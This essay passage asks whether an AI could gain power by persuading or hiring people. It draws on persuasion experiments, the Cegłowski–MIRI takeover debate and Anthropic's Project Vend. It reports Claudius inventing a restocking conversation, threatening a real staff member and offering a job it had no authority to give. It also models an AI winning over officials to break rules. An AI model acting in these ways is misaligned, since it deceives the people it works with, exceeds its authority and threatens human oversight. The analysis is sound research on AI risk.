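Most of these studies measured the effect of single conversations. A persuader who deals with the same people repeatedly has a further problem, because they learn what the persuader is like. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while a partner argued for one of two answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human partners earned money for each success.

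When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, people gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. The gap was larger for wrong answers, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the humans overall, so the advantage did not hold for language models in general.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question, to roughly four by the tenth. The human persuaders neither improved nor got worse. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. When participants stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference.

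Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI after seeing it argue for something false. The same pattern could arise if naturally suspicious people both catch more lies and follow less advice, but then it should have appeared with human partners too. A con man can move on to a new victim, but a persuader who can't has to keep adjusting as the same audience becomes harder to persuade, and nothing written before the first conversation records how that audience is changing.

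### Outside the paid survey

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through the argument. The experiments with debaters and canvassers also used only typed messages between strangers. A person's friends, doctor or colleagues have a standing that strangers lack, and a human may do better by voice or in person. The software stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of their messages, but it also slowed the humans down, and the AI's advantage was speed.

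It is much harder for a chatbot to say a lot about a subject to people who haven't agreed to a debate. The chatbot that Kalla and two colleagues told to argue quietly about universal basic income raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations. In those, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. The researchers had expected nearly every user to encounter the argument at least once. They had piloted the instructions extensively, partly by replaying users' earlier conversations to see how often the chatbot would bring up the policy. They discovered how rarely it would do so only by running the experiment, in which just a third of users had encountered the argument after five weeks. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

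The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

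The AI's lasting effect is still larger than the human one, but a persuader who wants lasting change has much less to learn from. If people's ratings again vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a tester needs about 3,800 people per variant to detect a 10% improvement in the immediate effect, and gets the result the same day. Detecting a 10% improvement in the lasting effect takes about 177,000 people per variant and a wait of at least five months for each result.

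## Influence over particular people when there are few chances to practise

Mass testing works because one shopper can stand in for another. The people who can provide money, permission or weapons differ a lot, and there are too few of them, central bankers for example, to test a message that way. A persuader who wants power has to win over a particular official, investor or commander. Chances to practise vary. A founder can pitch to 50 investors and lose little with each refusal, but an officer who asks a colleague to join a mutiny may never get to ask anyone else.

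### A request to a bank director

Suppose a new company wants a bank director to approve a $20 million loan that the bank's rules don't quite allow. The company could try to learn by trial and error, as the charity did with its fundraising letters, but it would have trouble at every step.

It can easily vary its pitch by writing 50 versions, but the director can hear only one of them fresh. If she turns that one down and gets another, she will compare the two and may wonder why the story has changed.

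The company could practise on directors at other banks. Suppose an ordinary pitch wins approval 10% of the time and a better one 20%. The company would need to try each pitch on about 200 directors to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. Each meeting might take weeks to arrange, and bankers talk to one another, so the practice could be exposed.

A bank director may take months to decide on a loan, and her decision is hard to interpret. She may refuse because the bank has already lent too much to the same industry, then politely give a different reason. If she approves the loan, she might have done so whatever the company said, and the company has no way to observe what she would have decided without the pitch.

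A single result gives very little basis for selecting a pitch. Suppose a company seeking a loan thinks its pitch is equally likely to be a good one, which works 30% of the time, or a bad one, which works 10% of the time. A refusal should lower its confidence that the pitch is good only from 50% to 44%, since even good pitches usually fail. An approval should raise it to 75%, but by then the company has its loan.

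Trying again is also harder than it was for the charity. Most people who ignored the charity's last letter have forgotten it by the next appeal, but the director has a file on the application she refused and may have warned her colleagues. The second attempt therefore starts from a worse position than the first.

The company does have some substitutes for practice. An hour's meeting contains dozens of exchanges, and the director's questions show what worries her, so a good listener can adjust along the way. OpenAI's o3 model mostly failed to do this in the persuasion game. A clever newcomer can also learn from the director's past loans and public speeches without alerting her. The company could even ask a language model to play her, but it could not check how accurate the imitation was, because it would have no record of how she responded to similar requests.

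### Cats, emus and people

In a talk published on the website Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence helps much with an unwilling target. He asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and try to coax it, but he couldn't make an unwilling cat go in, even if he had spent his whole career studying cats. Cegłowski thinks an AI on a server would be in a similar position, because it has no body and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He also suggests that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

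He then considers a genius with a body, such as Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could wrestle the cat, but that would have nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might do quite well. Groups of people can fail against animals too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and outlasted them.

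In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It argues that an AI doesn't need a body, because "in the modern economy, an internet connection is enough" to trade shares, make telephone calls and hire staff. An AI that needed to move a cat could pay somebody to do it through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. MIRI adds that people are easier to influence through words than cats are, because people cooperate, act on abstract ideas, and can be hired or blackmailed.

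MIRI is right about this difference, since nobody can get a cat into a carrier today by promising it a fish next week. But language also helps the person being influenced. A cat learns about carriers mostly from its own experience, whereas the bank director can look the company up, ask a colleague, or read a warning from another bank that lent to it last year.

People can also reject an argument they can't answer. Cegłowski imagines strangers in robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. Someone who can't find the flaw can still notice that the strangers look like a cult, and send them away. MIRI grants that appearances are some evidence but thinks people must eventually judge the argument itself. Its example is that people would have lost if they had bet against the Wright brothers because earlier attempts at flight had failed. MIRI's advice is good for settling a factual question,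 such as whether aeroplanes can fly, but a bank director mainly wants to avoid bad loans. A rule against unusual loans to strangers protects her from clever arguments, though it also makes her lose some good business.

Two of MIRI's answers support Kelly's position. MIRI responds to the example of Einstein's cat by saying that force is unnecessary for anyone with time for operant conditioning, which means rewarding an animal repeatedly until it behaves as the trainer wants. But operant conditioning is a form of trial and error, and it takes time. MIRI responds to the example of the emus by saying that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side, as when people went from chasing rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. This is probably true, but it took people a great many encounters with rats. A persuader who gets one meeting with the director has no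 chance to learn from repeated encounters.

### Skill learned from millions of other people

Perhaps someone could learn to influence the director by practising on other people. A surgeon removing a new patient's appendix has one attempt and no comparison group, but usually succeeds because the appendix is much like the hundreds the surgeon has already removed.

MIRI uses medicine to illustrate how much experience a machine could bring to a new case. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service deals with in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of the service's data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. A persuader trained on that many conversations would have dealt with many cautious bankers.

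Some evidence suggests that persuasive skill transfers to new people, since AI systems beat professional canvassers without having practised on the people they were persuading. Skill seems to transfer less well between kinds of request. In typed debates, the canvassers did no better than talented amateurs despite their experience, and AI's success at changing opinions did not predict its success at getting people to act.

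Large requests are rare. Nobody has talked even a hundred generals into a coup, for example, whereas surgeons have removed millions of appendixes. Even a record of ten million conversations may include hardly any in which a stranger asked for $20 million and got it. Studying the rest might teach a persuader how to sound trustworthy and when to stop talking, which would surely help with the director, but it would not show what makes directors break their own rules.

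### Searching for someone willing

A persuader who doesn't need this particular director can look for one who is already inclined to agree. If one director in 1,000 would approve the loan, a bank with 12 directors has about a 1% chance of having one who would, but 1,000 such banks would have about 12. Finding them takes no skill at changing minds. Fraudsters do something similar when they send letters that only the gullible will answer.

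A chatbot with millions of users may not have to search. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, describes the reaction when OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less. Large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers. The page points out that the model had not been trying to gather supporters, and raises the question of what a smart AI could do if it tried.

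This shows that a small share of a very large audience can become strongly attached to an AI. But these users had chosen to talk to the model, often for months, and wanted to keep something they liked. Their attachment doesn't show that they would have broken a rule at work for the model, or that many of them had jobs where breaking one would matter.

Searching also becomes dangerous when refusals can raise an alarm. Suppose a persuader approaches one person after another. Each agrees with probability *a*, raises an alarm that ends the project with probability *b*, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. Quiet refusals leave the persuader free to continue, so what matters is whether the first agreement comes before the first alarm. With an unlimited supply of people, the chance that it does is

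*a* / (*a* + *b*).

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the request matters.

| Request | Agrees (*a*) | Raises an alarm (*b*) | Chance of finding a helper before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sign in the street for pay | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Approve a loan against the rules | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Join a plot against the government | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |

If only three directors can approve the loan, the chance in the second row falls from 9% to under 3%, because the persuader will probably run out of people first.

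Intelligence could help a great deal here. A persuader who could pick out directors five times as likely to agree and half as likely to report the request would raise the 9% to 50%. Picking them out requires predicting how individuals will behave, and nobody seems to have tested whether simulations of people can predict if a given official would bend a rule.

### Whether a modest advantage is enough

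An AI might not need extraordinary powers of persuasion. Suppose a plan needs three people to agree, one after another, and each would say yes half the time. The plan succeeds 12.5% of the time. If a slightly better persuader raises each person's chance of agreeing to 60%, it succeeds 21.6% of the time. With five such plans, the chance that at least one works rises from 49% to 70%. MIRI makes a related argument that even small differences in technology have given one group of people a decisive advantage over another.

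The calculation assumes that one failed plan doesn't make the next one harder, which is doubtful if the people involved tell each other what happened. It also assumes that nobody on the other side gets better at persuading or at resisting persuasion, but people in the quiz experiment soon learned to distrust Claude.

Historical evidence can test the belief that a sufficiently gifted speaker can move a nation. Many people regard Adolf Hitler as the clearest example. German regional governments were worried enough about his speeches to ban him from speaking in public in 1925. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before at least 4.5 million people in total. His party won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and over 37% in July 1932.

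Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, asked how much of this rise the speeches caused. Hitler preferred populous, competitive places that he could easily reach, so they matched each place he visited with others he had been about equally likely to visit but had not, instead of using the rest of the country as the comparison. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two groups from one election to the next. They left out places close to the visited ones, where people might also have heard him or about him.

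Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Between 1930 and 1932, when the party gained most, the estimated effect on its vote was negative. Places with several speeches or very large crowds showed no clear difference from the others.

The one clear positive effect of Hitler's speeches came in the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, had limited the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times. Hitler gained over two million votes between the two rounds, and Selb and Munzert attribute some of them to the speeches. But he had started nearly 20 points behind, and the effect was far too weak to change the result unless the race had already been close.

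Selb and Munzert's study of Hitler's speeches is not a randomised experiment, and it can't detect an effect that spread evenly across the whole country. They think such an effect was probably small, because most of the press opposed Hitler and the party's own newspaper sold few copies. They measured what his visits added to the work of all the other Nazi speakers and organisers, not the effect of the party's propaganda as a whole. Still, their result fits the modern evidence that campaigns persuade few voters in general elections. Hitler had plenty of practice with immediate feedback from crowds, but this did not noticeably help him win votes in the towns where he spoke.

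Selb and Munzert do not rule out that the speeches raised money or recruited party members. Money and members could have done more to bring Hitler to power than a few extra votes, since he never won a majority in a free election. In August 1932 Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor. In January 1933 Hindenburg gave way, after the former chancellor Franz von Papen and some of Hindenburg's own advisers pressed him to. The party's millions of votes gave Hitler something to bargain with, but the final decision depended on a handful of people, and he could not have learned how to win them over by speaking to crowds.

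### Hiring instead of converting

A persuader who can pay doesn't have to change anybody's beliefs. People do things at work that they would never do for free, and few of them ask what their employer ultimately wants. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI could also trick people or simply ask for help, and compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison leaves out that those bosses had usually built up money, loyalty and a frightening reputation before prison, and had associates outside to enforce their orders.

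Many people are willing to do ordinary tasks. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical work, advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. It offers tasks such as inspecting a shop or collecting a package, and holds the payment in escrow, so a worker doesn't have to trust the AI to pay. But in *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes the site's success so far as symbolic. Profiles are easy to create, and their number doesn't show how many jobs people have done.

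RentAHuman also offers to collect data from people and to have them compare designs. An AI agent with money could therefore hire participants for its own persuasion tests, much as a campaign pays survey respondents. That would help it improve messages for the public, but the site is unlikely to have many bank directors on whom it could test messages.

### Project Vend

AI systems have also dealt with the same people over weeks or months. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers by text message. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves when it asked.

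The shop lost money, largely because customers persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and when somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

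Claudius was no better at managing its helpers. It once made up a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find someone else to restock.

Unlike the company approaching the bank director, Claudius's customers could try one story after another, saw within minutes whether it had worked, and lost nothing if it failed. Claudius did not stay on guard afterwards. It is much easier to learn to persuade a particular target that allows unlimited attempts and forgets them.

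Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius software for tracking customers and costs. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which it considers one of the most useful changes. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

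Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite its boss. The company had no comparison shop without these changes, and its staff had meanwhile grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to know how much each change helped.

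Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted on a name for the AI boss, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters later manipulated a version of Claudius into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

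Anthropic thinks many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. The habits that please millions of chatbot users were a weakness with a customer who wanted a discount, which is some evidence against assuming that skill gained on millions of people will transfer. The shop did improve through trial and error, but people did most of the learning, by watching Claudius fail and changing its tools and instructions.

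### AI managers with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs gave AI agents human employees. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona advertised on the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and decided which baristas to hire. A second agent, Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened a shop in San Francisco and hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026).

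AI agents can already recruit people for ordinary jobs without any special practice on them. The people who answered the advertisements wanted work, so the agents only had to offer it and choose among them. The San Francisco workers also didn't have to depend on an AI, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The trial therefore doesn't show how many people would accept a job from an AI if no company employed them or guaranteed their pay.

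The agents have been worse at running the businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first weeks the café took $5,700 in sales while Mona spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of this was for setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs says this happened because earlier orders no longer fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

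Luna had a similar problem with an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs finally told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. A co-founder said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

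These failures seem to come more from poor memory than from poor persuasion, and better memory might fix many of them. But a manager with two employees would still have few chances to learn what motivates either one. Uber had enough drivers to test its messages on them. MIRI expects copies of an AI to share whatever each one learns, so an agent that ran 10,000 shops could pool its experience of 20,000 workers and run proper experiments on them, though it would mostly learn about routine matters such as getting shop assistants to arrive on time.

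A company can also buy someone's labour more easily than the use of their authority. It can advertise for a barista and choose among the applicants, but it can't advertise for a bank director who will break her employer's rules. If it offers her money to approve a loan, the offer is a bribe, and she can report it even if she would never have reported an attempt to persuade her without money.
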